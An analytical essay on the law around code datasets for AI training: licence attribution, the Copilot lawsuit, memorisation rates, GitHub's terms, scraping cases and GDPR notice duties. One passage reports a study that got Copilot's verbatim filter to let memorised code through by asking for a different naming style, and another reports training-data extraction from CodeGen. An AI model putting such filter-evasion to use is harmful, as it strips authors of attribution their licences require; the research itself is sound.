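Developers who want to rely on the licence for permission can still use version 3, but they should keep only the files labelled "permissive". It would also help to drop files marked "vendored" (third-party code that a project keeps inside its own repository) and to search the rest for copyleft notices. These steps will not catch a GPL file whose notice somebody has deleted. To find one, developers would have to trace the file through the histories of other projects, as Jahanshahi and Mockus did.

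## Whether attribution duties survive training

Even when code is correctly labelled "permissive", a collector who relies on the licence has to keep the author's notice with the code, except under a few licences such as MIT No Attribution. This duty could apply when someone publishes a dataset, when a developer trains a model on it, or when the model writes code for a user.

MIT's attribution condition makes no exception for copies that stay inside a company, whereas the BSD and Apache conditions apply only to people who redistribute the code. A company that trains privately on a BSD project therefore owes nobody a notice. If it trains on an MIT project, it can comply by keeping the LICENSE file in its own storage.

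Releasing the trained model is harder, because the model may count as a copy of what it has memorised. The Munich court took that view in its November 2025 ruling on song lyrics. In the same month the High Court in London held, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, that an image model is not an infringing copy if it doesn't store its training pictures. If the Munich view applied to code, anyone offering a model for download would need to include notices for everything it had memorised, which no developer can list reliably. The cautious alternative is a file with the notices for the whole training set, but it might run to millions of names and would be of little use.

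### Publishing a dataset

A dataset publisher makes and distributes copies. If a file opens with a comment naming its author and licence, the notice normally stays with the file. But many projects put the notice only in a LICENSE file at the top of the repository, and a dataset arranged file by file separates that notice from the code.

Provenance metadata partly makes up for this. Someone who knows the repository, commit and file path can look up the original and find its notice. The licence label alone is not enough, since "MIT" doesn't include the name that belongs in the copyright line.

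BigCode leaves its users to look up the attribution that a licence requires. *Legal issue(s)* objects to this, and its reading of the MIT licence is the better one. Creative Commons licences expressly allow credit through a link to a page with the required information, but the MIT licence has no such provision.

Links also fail if an owner deletes a repository or makes it private, because users can then recover the notice only from an archive. If the dataset names a project that copied the file from elsewhere, even a careful user will credit the wrong person.

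Publishers could remedy this fairly easily, at least for code whose origin they have identified correctly, by storing each repository's licence files once and linking them to its code. Benchmarks that include snapshots of entire repositories, as two of those in Long Code Arena do, should already have the licence files.

### The lawsuit over Copilot

The main court case about attribution concerns model output. In November 2022, a group of anonymous programmers filed a proposed class action against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex. FindLaw's copy of *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc*, the trial judge's first order, sets out their argument. GitHub offered users a menu of 13 licences when they created a repository, and 11 of these required credit to the owner, a copyright notice and the licence terms. Each programmer had published code under one of the 11. The programmers alleged that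 Copilot reproduced licensed code with these details missing or wrong.

The programmers made twelve claims, including fraud, unfair competition and violations of privacy law, but they did not claim ordinary copyright infringement. The law firm Skadden (2023) explains that open-source licences generally don't restrict how people use the code, so the programmers could not argue that training on it was an infringing use and had to rely on the missing attribution.

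The programmers' most valuable claim was under section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which protects copyright management information (CMI), including the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence terms. The law forbids intentionally removing or altering CMI, or distributing copies of a work knowing that someone has removed it. Either act is a violation only if the person knows, or has reason to know, that it will help or hide an infringement. Damages start at $2,500 per violation. The programmers estimated that if Copilot had given each of its 1.2 million users one offending suggestion, the companies would owe at least $9 billion.

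### Two years of dismissals

Judge Jon Tigar issued his first ruling in Doe v. GitHub in May 2023. The programmers suing had shown Copilot reproducing other people's code but not their own, so they couldn't seek damages. They could still ask for an injunction, because there was a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code in future. Tigar dismissed most of the other claims, some permanently, but kept the claims for breach of the open-source licences and for removing copyright management information (CMI) and distributing code without it.

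The programmers then checked whether Copilot's suggestions contained their own code. According to the judge's second order, *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (N.D. Cal. 2024), they said that when they typed in the first few lines of a function one of them had published under the GPL, Copilot supplied the rest with only "cosmetic" differences. Another had written two software tests, and they said that Copilot completed the second word for word when given the first test and the name of the second.

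The companies objected that the programmers had created their own injury and that no real user would type such prompts. "Maybe so," Tigar replied, but he let the three people whose code had appeared seek damages.

They lost on a different point, because their complaint also said that Copilot's output was more often modified than verbatim. Sookman (2024), a Canadian copyright lawyer, reports that Tigar agreed with the companies that section 1202(b) applies only when someone removes the information from an identical copy. He dismissed the DMCA claims but let the plaintiffs try again. He also dismissed claims such as unjust enrichment, because federal copyright law already covers the rights they were meant to protect.

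In June 2024 Judge Tigar dismissed the DMCA claims for good. The programmers had cited research on how models memorise code, and The Verge Today reports that Tigar pointed to its statement that Copilot "rarely emits memorized code in benign situations". The claim for breach of the open-source licences survived, according to National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*.

### The appeal

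Tigar let the programmers appeal the question of whether section 1202(b) requires an identical copy before the rest of the case was finished. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed in December 2024 to hear the appeal.

Publishers sided with the programmers. STM, a trade association for academic publishers, and several others argued that the requirement contradicts the wording of the law and leaves written works, which are easy to alter, poorly protected. If they are right, a plagiarist could change a few words of an article, delete the author's name and escape section 1202. Authors Alliance (2025), a group that supported the companies, argued that the section covers unlawful copying of whole works or large excerpts, but not new adaptations. In a note for the *Stanford Law Review*, Bersh (2026) proposed as a compromise that language model developers be liable only for output that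 exactly matches training data, a kind of output they have the technical means to avoid.

In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, decided on 16 September 2026, Judge Eric Miller (2026) accepted that the programmers had standing, because they faced a real enough risk of injury, but rejected their claim. The programmers' own complaint said that Copilot picks up statistical patterns from its training code and uses them to predict what comes next. It doesn't delete the notice from an existing file. On that description, Miller wrote, Copilot and Codex "create new works that never contained that information", so they do not "remove or alter" anything.

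The ruling depends on whether anyone removed the information, and similarity alone doesn't settle that. The programmers lost even though they had alleged "essentially verbatim" copies of their code. In this respect the court favoured the companies more than Bersh's proposal would, since under that proposal an exact match could bring liability.

The court's reading seems the more natural one, because the law forbids removing attribution, and a duty to add it to new text would need different wording. Still, the distinction may seem artificial to an author, whose function has appeared without their name either way, and the reading leaves authors with little protection against a model that has memorised their work.

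CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), an article by a technology trade association that had filed a brief for the companies, quotes the opinion as holding that "merely alleging that a similar or derivative work does not include the CMI" is not enough without facts showing removal. The article adds that the ruling is not a blanket defence, and that close similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed the CMI.

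### What the ruling leaves open

The programmers also wanted to argue that the companies had removed their notices earlier, while preparing or using the training data. The court declined to consider this "input" theory because the programmers had forfeited it. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that they hadn't given the court sufficient notice that they wished to pursue it. Because the theory failed on procedural grounds, other authors can still raise it.

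Meta's 2023 paper on its first LLaMA model described keeping only GitHub projects under the Apache, BSD and MIT licences, then removing "boilerplate, such as headers" from the files. Many programmers put the copyright notice in the header, so Meta may well have deleted notices that these licences require people to keep.

Sookman (2025) reports that in December 2025 a federal judge in New York let claims proceed against OpenAI for intentionally removing copyright management information (CMI). In June, however, Judge Chhabria had rejected a similar claim against Meta after finding that its training on books was fair use. He reasoned that if the training doesn't infringe copyright, removing CMI can't help or hide an infringement. Claims over CMI removed from training data may therefore succeed only where the fair use defence fails.

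The Ninth Circuit's ruling helps a dataset publisher less than it helps a company whose model generates code, because the publisher copies existing files and may omit the LICENSE file that came with them. An author would still have to prove that the publisher omitted it intentionally and had reason to know that doing so would help or hide infringement. A publisher that names every source repository and tells users to follow the licences has a good argument against such a claim.

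Two claims for breach of contract also remain. One alleges that the companies broke the open-source licences by reproducing code without attribution, and the other concerns the sale of licensed material. The companies could object that an attribution clause is only a condition of copyright permission, not a promise that an author can enforce as a contract, but The Decoder reports that Tigar saw no bar to a contract claim even if the terms are closer to conditions. In March 2026 another judge of the same court held that copyright law didn't displace Reddit's contract claims against Anthropic over scraped posts, according to the law firm Crowell. That ruling helps the programmers somewhat, although their demand for credit whenever code is copied looks more like a copyright claim than Reddit's does.

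The programmers suing over Copilot would have to show that the companies accepted the licences. A company that relies on fair use will deny that it needed a licence. Damages would also be hard to prove, because an author who gives code away loses little money when someone omits the credit. An order requiring Copilot to identify its sources might be worth more to the programmers than any damages they could prove.

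The programmers don't appear to have asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and the usual deadline passed on 30 September 2026. If they didn't ask, they have until 15 December to ask the Supreme Court to hear it, unless they get an extension. The contract claims are still before Judge Tigar.

PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the decision one day later against music publishers who accuse the company of removing CMI from song lyrics. The programmers never brought an ordinary copyright claim, so one over a long passage of reproduced code is still possible.

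### How often models reproduce code

The legal dispute matters more because models repeat some of their training data. The measured rate depends heavily on what counts as a repetition.

Before Copilot's public launch, Albert Ziegler examined for GitHub 453,780 Python suggestions that the tool had made to about 300 employees (*GitHub Copilot research recitation*, 2021). He found 473 that shared at least 60 consecutive words or symbols with the training code. After he discarded trivial matches, such as standard lists and repetitive sequences, 41 remained, or about one for every ten weeks that a person used Copilot. GitHub later said that about 1% of suggestions had a match longer than roughly 150 characters, and the programmers used this figure in their complaint.

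*LiCoEval* (2024) tested attribution by asking 14 models to write functions that already existed in open-source projects. When a model's output passed a threshold for "striking similarity", meaning a resemblance too close for the model to have arrived at it independently, the study checked whether the model could name the right licence. Most models failed to give accurate licence information, and they did especially badly with copyleft code.

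| Measurement | What counted | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's 2021 study, all matches | At least 60 words or symbols in common | 0.1% |
| GitHub's 2021 study, after review | The same, without trivial matches | 0.01% |
| GitHub's later figure | A match longer than about 150 characters | About 1% |
| *LiCoEval*, 14 models | Striking similarity to an existing function | 0.88% to 2.01% |

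Even a low rate produces many copies in a product with millions of users. At 1%, a programmer who sees 100 suggestions a day would get about one match a day. But many matches are probably of little concern to any particular author. All 41 of Ziegler's cases appeared in at least ten different files, and most appeared in more than a hundred. The most common was the text of the GPL, which Copilot suggested for an empty file.

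Deliberate attempts to extract code give much higher figures. In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023) identified training samples that seemed likely to be extractable and recovered 47% of them from CodeGen, an open code model. That figure shows how much a model can retain, but a programmer doing ordinary work will see far less memorised code.

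None of these numbers comes from the models that programmers use in late 2026. Current models often write entire files or projects on their own, so a rate per suggestion would be hard to apply to them. They may also be better at naming licences, but a licence that a model names from memory would still need checking against the source.

### Tools that trace output to its source

BigCode released two tools with its StarCoder model in 2023. One lets programmers quickly check, from a code editor, whether stretches of at least 50 characters appear in the training data. It uses a compact index called a Bloom filter, which can report false matches and can't show where a real match came from. To find the source, the programmer has to use the other tool, a search engine over the training data, and then follow the result to the repository and its licence.

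This leaves attribution to the user, as with the dataset. BigCode warns on its StarCoder 2 page that the model can produce training code verbatim, and that the code's licence may require attribution. It makes sense to warn programmers, since anyone who ships copied code is distributing it. But few people will look up every function that an assistant writes, and someone who uses StarCoder through another company's product may never see the warning.

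GitHub Copilot compares a suggestion and some of the surrounding code with an index of public repositories on GitHub. Users can block suggestions that match, which avoids the attribution problem. If they allow matches, Copilot's code referencing feature shows links to the matching repositories and the licences found there.

Copilot's code referencing needs a match of about 150 characters, so it misses short passages. It also misses code from other forges, such as Codeberg, and anything newer than the latest update of its index. When it finds the same function in 40 repositories under different licences, the user still has to work out who wrote it. It can also match a repository that Copilot never trained on, because it searches code on GitHub and doesn't trace how the model produced the suggestion.

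A more serious weakness of Copilot's blocking filter is that it can miss copies with small changes. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) got Copilot to produce memorised code despite the filter by prompting for a slightly different style, such as one with French variable names. The program was otherwise much the same, but it no longer matched the original text. An ordinary user could get the same result by accident, since Copilot tends to follow the naming conventions of the file it is working in. The MIT condition could still apply to such a copy, because renaming the variables doesn't turn someone else's function into a new one.

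## What platform terms allow a collector to do

A collector who has complied with the licence and its notices must also follow the terms of the site that hosts the code. Bogomolov and colleagues justified their benchmarks partly by saying that the collection was in line with GitHub's acceptable-use policies. That is mostly right for research like theirs, but the policies govern the use of GitHub's site, and following them doesn't give anyone a right to copy another person's code.

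### The acceptable-use policies, clause by clause

Section 7 of GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* lists the purposes for which people may use information from the site. Researchers may use "public, non-personal information" for research, but only if any resulting publications are open access (free for anyone to read). Archivists may use public information for archiving. The list does not include training commercial models.

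GitHub's research clause doesn't require researchers to work at a university, so a company's research lab can rely on it. Its open-access condition applies to "any publications", so on a literal reading, a lab that publishes nothing hasn't broken it. GitHub doesn't specify whether a dataset counts as a publication, but a dataset anyone can download for free would presumably meet the condition.

The limit to non-personal information is harder to meet. Commits record the contributor's name and email address, and bug reports carry usernames. Even the copyright line that the MIT License requires people to keep usually contains a name, so a researcher who deleted every name to comply with section 7 would breach the licence. GitHub almost certainly didn't intend that. A sensible researcher would keep the copyright notices and drop any other personal details that the research doesn't need.

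Under Section 8, anyone who collects personal information may use it only for purposes authorised by the person it concerns. They must keep it reasonably secure and respond promptly to complaints and removal requests from GitHub or its users. Because the duty to respond comes under the heading "Privacy", a collector could argue that it covers personal details and not code. It also requires only a response, which could be a refusal.

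Section 6 forbids people to "reproduce, duplicate, copy, sell, resell or exploit any portion of the Service" without GitHub's written permission. This probably covers cloning GitHub's website or reselling access to it, but not copying users' code. GitHub's terms of service define "the Service" as the applications, software, products and services that GitHub provides, and use a separate term, "Content", for code and other material available through them.

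Other rules limit how a collector may download. The policies forbid placing an undue burden on GitHub's servers, and the terms forbid sharing API tokens to get round its rate limits. An API lets programs request data, and a token identifies the account making the request. Each person may have one free personal account and one free machine account for automated tasks, so a collector may not open extra free accounts to download faster.

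### From scraping to any use

GitHub's list of permitted purposes used to cover only scraping, which the November 2020 wording defined as extracting data with a bot or web crawler. The definition excluded the API, which had its own terms, so a researcher who collected bug reports through the API didn't have to publish open access.

By September 2021, GitHub had changed the section's heading from "Scraping and API Usage Restrictions" to "Information Usage Restrictions". The same two purposes now applied to information from the site whether it was scraped, collected through the API or "obtained otherwise". The current policies keep this wording. The new version also named unsolicited email to users as a forbidden use, which affects collectors who hope to email authors.

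The words "obtained otherwise" could cover many ways of getting data, including through third parties. BigCode, for instance, took its list of repositories from GH Archive, a third-party project. Reading that list was neither scraping GitHub nor using its API under the 2020 wording, but under the 2021 wording GitHub could argue that the list is still information from its service, whoever supplies it.

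### Does GitHub forbid commercial training?

Section 7 allows research and archiving without stating that everything else is forbidden, and the terms of service suggest that its list of permitted uses is not complete. Still, the section's heading suggests a restriction, and a cautious lawyer might tell a company to treat the list as complete.

GitHub's clause on lawful use of public repositories applies except where the terms contain a specific restriction. A collector can therefore argue that a list of permitted purposes does not specifically restrict other purposes. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, lists the clause as an April 2026 addition.

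A clause on "access reciprocity" strengthens this argument. Anyone who uses automated means to collect public content from GitHub for a commercially available AI model gives up the right to enforce terms that would stop GitHub from collecting public data on their own sites, and promises not to block GitHub by technical means. The clause exempts academic research and any company whose products had fewer than 700 million monthly users, counting those of its parent and subsidiaries. In practice it affects only a few companies, such as Google and Meta. The clause was in the terms before April 2026 and was still there in September.

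GitHub's policies are better read as allowing an outsider to collect the contents of public repositories for a commercial model, because GitHub would have little reason to set conditions for commercial training if the policies already prohibited it. Other information, such as user profiles, remains subject to section 7. Bug reports could count as either repository contents or other information, because users post them in a repository's issue tracker and not among its files.

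### The licences that users give

GitHub has more than once changed the licence that authors give it. In 2017, after nearly 100 comments on a draft of new terms, GitHub narrowed the licence it was asking for.

In April 2026 GitHub broadened the licence again. The old terms did not let GitHub sell users' content or, except for some archiving programmes, use it outside its own service. According to ConductAtlas, the new version drops both limits and adds that AI training by GitHub and its affiliates "does not constitute a sale". The old definition of "GitHub" already included affiliates such as Microsoft, so the larger change is to what the code may be used for. Microsoft may now use it to train its own models that are unrelated to GitHub.

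In its announcement, GitHub called the rewritten section plainer and told users that they still own their content. It mentioned affiliates and AI models, but not the deleted sentence about selling. That sentence may still matter in the lawsuit over Copilot, because one of the remaining contract claims concerns the sale of licensed material, and new terms would not normally excuse a breach of the old ones.

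Under the terms, authors also agree not to assert their right to credit against GitHub or its affiliates when those companies use the code under this licence. They make no such promise to anyone else, so an outside collector still has to keep the notices.

Even GitHub's licence doesn't cover all the code on the site, because uploaders can grant rights only in what they created. A student who uploads an application containing somebody else's GPL library can license their own code to GitHub, but not the library, whose author may never have had an account. To use the library, GitHub and Microsoft must rely on the GPL or a copyright exception, as any outsider would. So much code is copied that the same must be true of a large share of the files on the site.

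Other users' right to fork a project is no substitute for the author's licence either, since it doesn't reach a dataset on Hugging Face.

### Training on what people do in Copilot

GitHub's training on interaction data from Copilot is separate from the collection of public code, and outsiders have no access to the data.

GitHub may collect prompts, suggestions, the surrounding code, file names and information on how the user moves around a project. The company's first models used publicly available data and hand-made samples. It later added interaction data from Microsoft employees and found that users accepted more of the resulting suggestions in several programming languages.

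| Material | Training by GitHub and Microsoft | Training by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Code in a public repository | Allowed by the terms, with no opt-out | Needs the author's licence or a copyright exception |
| Copilot interaction data, individual plans | Allowed unless the user opts out | No access |
| Copilot interaction data, business and enterprise plans | Not allowed | No access |
| Code stored in a private repository | Not allowed | No access |

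GitHub promises not to train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the stored files. But when someone on an individual plan uses Copilot in a private project, the code Copilot reads becomes interaction data, and GitHub may train on it unless that user has opted out. The user may not have written the code. For example, a freelancer who never checks the setting could pass on parts of a client's private program.

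Developers in the European Economic Area and the UK can also object to GitHub's use of their personal data, because GitHub relies there on "legitimate interest", a ground in data protection law that doesn't require consent. This right protects personal data and wouldn't let an author withdraw ordinary code.

### Three collectors

Suppose a university team builds a benchmark from 50 MIT-licensed projects, posts the files on Hugging Face and describes them in an open-access paper. Section 7 of GitHub's policies allows the research, and the MIT License allows the team to distribute the files with their notices. If the team adds a project that has no licence, GitHub's policies still allow the research, but the team needs a copyright exception to post that project's code. A datasheet that cites the platform's rules therefore still needs the statement about licences.

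A company that trains a commercial model on the same 50 projects can't easily call this research. It would rely on GitHub's clause about lawful use of public repositories, and the MIT License makes the use lawful. If the company has 700 million monthly users, it also accepts the reciprocity clause. It should leave out contributors' profiles and consider carefully whether to include bug reports, since section 7 may allow their collection only for research and archiving.

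Suppose a firm downloads the university's benchmark from Hugging Face and trains a product on it. The firm can't rely on the team's research purpose. The team has done nothing wrong, because Section 7 doesn't require researchers to control what later users do. The firm's right to use the code comes from the MIT License, as it would if the firm had copied the projects itself. Whether GitHub's terms apply to the firm is less clear. It took nothing from GitHub's servers, but its programmers very probably have GitHub accounts, and GitHub could argue that "obtained otherwise" includes a copy from Hugging Face.

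### Who can enforce the terms

GitHub can easily enforce its terms by suspending an account or cutting off API access, and it has full discretion over whether to act. Under the terms, GitHub doesn't waive a rule by failing to enforce it, so a company can't treat GitHub's silence about a well-known dataset as approval.

Authors have much weaker grounds for enforcing the terms, because the contract is between GitHub and the collector. California law, which governs the terms, sometimes lets people enforce a contract that others made for their benefit. An author might argue that GitHub wrote its policies for users' benefit, citing its promise to resolve disputes "in favor of protecting users as a whole", but a promise to users as a whole is a weak basis for one person's claim. Authors have also agreed to release GitHub from claims arising out of their disputes with other users, so they would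 struggle to force it to intervene. Their realistic legal remedy is copyright, through a takedown notice to the site that hosts the dataset or a lawsuit against the collector.

GitHub's definition of a user includes anyone who has visited the website, but that definition alone doesn't create a contract with a visitor. US courts generally ask whether the visitor had reasonable notice of the terms and did something to accept them. A collector who signs up for an account has plainly accepted the terms, but someone who downloads a public repository through Git without logging in may never have seen them.

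Meta ran into a related problem when it sued Bright Data, which sells scraped data and scraping tools. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, an article by Rub, a law professor at Ohio State University, explains that Meta lost in January 2024 because Bright Data had scraped Facebook and Instagram without logging in. The court held that this was not "use" of either site under its terms. GitHub's broader definition of "use" might avoid that result, but GitHub would still have to prove that the visitor accepted its terms.

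The March 2026 order in Reddit's case against Anthropic is more favourable to platforms. Judge Trina Thompson wrote that Reddit's user agreement bound both companies. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, points out that the order only decided which court should hear the case. The judge relied on Reddit's allegations, including that Anthropic's bots had made 100,000 visits, and Anthropic had not yet had to answer them. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer described the supposed contract as "an allegation of a bargain".

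### When scraping terms collide with copyright

Even a collector who has accepted the terms may have a defence under preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims, including some contract claims. Preemption matters a great deal for forges because they write rules about code that belongs to other people.

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), in the Northern District of California, X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data for scraping posts and selling them. X takes a non-exclusive licence from its users and leaves them the copyright in their posts, much as GitHub does with code. Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, refused to let X enforce its ban on copying because the ban interfered with users' right to decide who may copy their posts, prevented copying that would be fair use, and restricted the use of facts, such as lists of followers, that copyright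 law leaves free to everyone.

He did let X pursue its complaints about access, which don't depend on who owns the posts. X alleged that scrapers used fake accounts and constantly changing internet addresses to get past its limits. Scrapers made up only 3 to 5% of its traffic but 99% of the requests in some parts of the site, and X claimed to spend over $100 million a year on extra servers as a result.

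Alsup's reasoning should apply even more strongly to open-source code. Most people who post on X have never said who may copy their posts, whereas a developer who releases a project under the MIT licence has given everyone permission. If GitHub sued a company for training on that project, it would be using its own terms to withdraw permission the developer gave. For unlicensed code, a GitHub ban on training would be consistent with the developer's default rights but would still conflict with fair use.

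In the *Reddit* order, Thompson held that copyright law did not displace Reddit's claims, but she was answering a different question from Alsup. She applied the Copyright Act's own test, which is whether the claims were equivalent to copyright claims, and found that they were not. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc v Anthropic PBC* (2026) explains that she relied on the agreement's limits on "methods of access", which copyright law doesn't regulate. Reddit also complained about strain on its servers and about its privacy promises to users. Alsup asked whether enforcing the terms would undermine the purposes of copyright law, and Anthropic can probably still raise that question as a defence in the state court.

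Rub thinks Alsup asked the right question and that Alsup's approach, if it prevails, could threaten almost every ban on scraping, but he doubts it will be the last word. In 2022, a federal appeals court in New York held that the Copyright Act preempted a contract claim over scraping that the lyrics site Genius had brought against Google. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has tended to reject preemption defences under the Act's own test. LinkedIn won its long dispute with the data company hiQ by enforcing its user agreement. The Ninth Circuit's view matters most because GitHub's terms send most disputes to courts in San Francisco.

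A collector should currently expect courts to take GitHub's rules on accounts, rate limits and server load seriously, and probably those on personal information too. It is much more doubtful that courts would enforce the open-access condition or any ban on commercial use where the author's licence allows the use.

### Other forges and Software Heritage

A collector who adds code from another forge has to check that site's terms separately. GitLab complicates this because organisations can run its software on their own servers, as Debian and the GNOME desktop project do. GitLab.com's terms don't govern those sites, so collecting a dataset of "GitLab projects" may mean checking the terms of dozens of separate hosts.

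Codeberg objects to heavy crawling, but its pledge not to train on its users' code doesn't bind outsiders. SourceHut has been stricter. The terms that DeVault quoted in 2025 allowed automated collection for search engines, open-access research and archiving but, unlike GitHub's, explicitly prohibited it for training models unless SourceHut's staff gave permission. Crawlers also had to obey robots.txt and identify their operators.

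On Alsup's reasoning, a US court might still refuse to enforce a ban like SourceHut's for openly licensed code. In the EU, the ban's effect would depend on whether it counts as an opt-out from text and data mining. The directive gives the right to opt out to the rightholder, and a forge doesn't own its users' code, so SourceHut would have to show that it was opting out on the authors' behalf.

Some collectors bypass the forges and use Software Heritage, a non-profit archive in France that copies public code from many forges. In a 2023 statement on language models for code, it set conditions for anyone who trains on its archive. Developers must release the resulting model under a suitable open licence, together with the documentation and tools needed to use it. They must identify the training data precisely, for example by publishing the archive's identifier for each file. Where possible,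 authors should be able to exclude their code before training begins.

These conditions require more openness than GitHub does, and they exclude companies that want to keep their models private. Downloading the files for version 2 of The Stack in bulk requires an agreement with Software Heritage and its host, the French research institute Inria.

Software Heritage doesn't own the code either, so it can't forbid a company to train on a copy from somewhere else. But it controls bulk access to its own collection and can refuse it to a developer who won't accept the conditions. Such an agreement may also be easier to enforce in an American court than a forge's standard terms. Rub argues that the case for preemption is much weaker for a negotiated contract than for terms that one side has posted on a website for everybody.

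## Whether authors are told, and whether they could be

A collector can follow the licence and the forge's terms without any author ever hearing about the dataset, and this is what usually happens.

### What dataset builders report

Bogomolov and colleagues didn't notify anyone about Long Code Arena or ask for consent, but they offered removal. Xu and Quispe (2026), who both work at GitHub, took nearly the same approach in *Industry Classification of GitHub Repositories Using the North American Industry Classification System*. Their dataset holds the READMEs and descriptions of 6,588 public repositories, each labelled with the industry it serves. They considered notice "infeasible and unnecessary at the scale of millions of source repositories". They note that users accept in GitHub's terms that public repositories are visible, but concede that nobody specifically agreed to the labelling.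 Owners can ask for removal by email.

The size of the collection is a weak excuse for not contacting repository owners. Xu and Quispe started with 1.37 million repositories but published fewer than 7,000, and they could have written to the owners of the selected repositories. Their employer also has an account on file for every owner, which no outside collector has.

Hugging Face provides a lookup tool and an opt-out for version 3 of The Stack, but its documentation does not mention messaging individual owners. Counting this one, three collections from 2024 to 2026 offer removal, but none reports telling authors individually or asking them first.

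Some teams treat such questions as irrelevant to code. *MHRC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for completing hardware code, states in its ethics checklist that its data came from public repositories and that the research involved no human subjects.

Dataset builders can get permission in advance when somebody will pay for it. The company Fermatix AI built *CIDR* from code that other companies supplied under data-sharing agreements, and it owes them a royalty per line when it sublicenses the dataset. Those companies know about the dataset, though their programmers may not.

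### Who learns from a lookup tool

BigCode did more than most to publicise its work. Hughes and colleagues list webinars, conference meetups, social media posts and "Am I in The Stack?", a page where developers can look up their repositories. But BigCode released the dataset on 27 October 2022 and added the lookup page and opt-out process only on 15 November, so for 19 days anyone could download the code while developers had no simple way to check whether theirs was included. By early May 2023, users had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times.

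A lookup page helps only developers who already suspect that the dataset includes their work, and it doesn't notify anyone else. NixOS contributors discussed the dataset in *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"* because one of them had raised it, but most small projects have nobody who follows such news.

Xu and Quispe's dataset is harder to check. To protect privacy, they removed the owners' names and the links from the published file, leaving only each repository's short name. For 447 rows, another row has the same name, so an owner might have to compare README texts to find their project.

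### Why individual notice is difficult

The training set for version 3 of The Stack covers 173 million repositories. *Teaching Mining Software Repositories* (Codabux, Fard and colleagues, 2025) warns researchers that many repositories on GitHub are short-lived, inactive or student assignments. Git stores an email address with each commit, but the address may belong to a university or employer the contributor left years ago. GitHub also lets people commit under a no-reply address, which accepts no mail.

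Hugging Face downloaded only the current snapshot of each repository, without its history, so it didn't collect the email addresses recorded in commits. To notify contributors, it would have to gather millions of addresses that the dataset doesn't need.

Bogomolov and colleagues downloaded 4,343 repositories, each with at least ten contributors. Writing to every contributor about every project would take more than 43,000 messages. Writing only to the owners would take at most 4,343, but would leave out most of the people who wrote the code.

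### Would a notice count as spam?

GitHub forbids using information from its site for "spamming purposes, including for the purposes of sending unsolicited emails to users". Read literally, this covers any unsolicited email, even a useful notice about a dataset.

A collector could argue that the rule covers only spamming, since its other example is selling personal information to recruiters and job boards. On that reading, one message that advertises nothing and explains how to object would be allowed. GitHub also requires collectors to respond to "do not contact" requests, which suggests that it expects some contact. But the same section allows collectors to use personal information only for purposes the user has authorised, and a developer who commits code hasn't authorised mail about datasets.

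In practice, the number of messages probably matters most. GitHub is unlikely to punish a researcher who writes individually to 43 project owners, and the researcher could avoid the email rule by posting in each project's issue tracker. Millions of emails would look like spam whatever they contained, and millions of automated posts would violate GitHub's separate ban on excessive bulk activity.

A collector can also ask GitHub to approve a notice to authors before sending it. The team behind *PHANTOM* (2019), a tool for finding well-engineered projects, made a similar agreement with GitHub on how and for how long it would download repositories. It would be odd for GitHub to object to a notice that the law requires, since GitHub also tells users in its policies to obey the law.

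Researchers who recruit developers for surveys have met a similar problem. *Worse Than Spam* (2017) finds that taking developers' email addresses from GHTorrent, a collection of GitHub data, would clearly violate a survey-research code of ethics, and suggests public calls for participants instead. *Pushed by Accident* (2022), a security study, recruited developers from GitHub and then advised other researchers against doing so. Developers might mind a notice less than a survey invitation, though, because they wouldn't have to do anything in response.

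### What data protection law adds

A copyright licence doesn't settle what a collector may do with personal data. Code files contain names in copyright lines, email addresses in comments, and sometimes passwords or access keys left in by mistake. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information that identifies a person directly or indirectly, including names, most email addresses, and a key if someone can link it to its owner. The person identified may have had no part in choosing the licence. For example, if a freelancer uploads a test file containing a client's customer list under the MIT License, the licence doesn't change the customers' rights.

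The most detailed guidance on scraping is *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. The guidelines are a draft, and the EDPB took comments on them until 30 October. They address private organisations that scrape data to train generative AI, so they don't directly cover universities or datasets meant only for evaluation. The GDPR can still apply to both.

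Every use of personal data needs a legal basis. The EDPB thinks consent will rarely work for scraping, because a collector can't reach everyone beforehand, and it adds that people who post data publicly haven't thereby consented to scraping. Companies therefore usually rely on legitimate interest, which has three conditions:

1. The company has a lawful, clearly stated and real interest.
2. It needs the personal data for that purpose, and no less intrusive method would work as well.
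3. The interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh the company's interest.

Building a coding assistant should meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet for personal details, because a model can learn to program without anyone's email address. The third depends partly on what people could expect. The EDPB contrasts an open platform that warns users about scraping with one that blocks bots and forbids AI training. GitHub, whose terms discuss the collection of public content for AI models, is closer to the open platform, and SourceHut is closer to the restrictive one. Neither comparison helps with the freelancer's customer list, because those customers never used the platform.

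### The duty to tell people

A company that relies on legitimate interest doesn't have to ask people for consent, but it still has to inform them. Under Article 14 of the GDPR, an organisation that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person must tell that person what data it has, where it got the data and why it wants it, normally within a month.

The article makes an exception where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB tells collectors to weigh that effort against the effect on people who are not told, considering how many there are, how old the data is and what safeguards exist. It warns companies not to rely on the exception routinely unless they are working on archiving, research or statistics.

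In one of its examples, a developer collects up to 20 years of posts from thousands or millions of people, without direct identifiers, and has no means of contacting them. The developer may publish a general notice instead of informing each person. In another example, a company collects two years of discussions among 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses, and must inform each of them.

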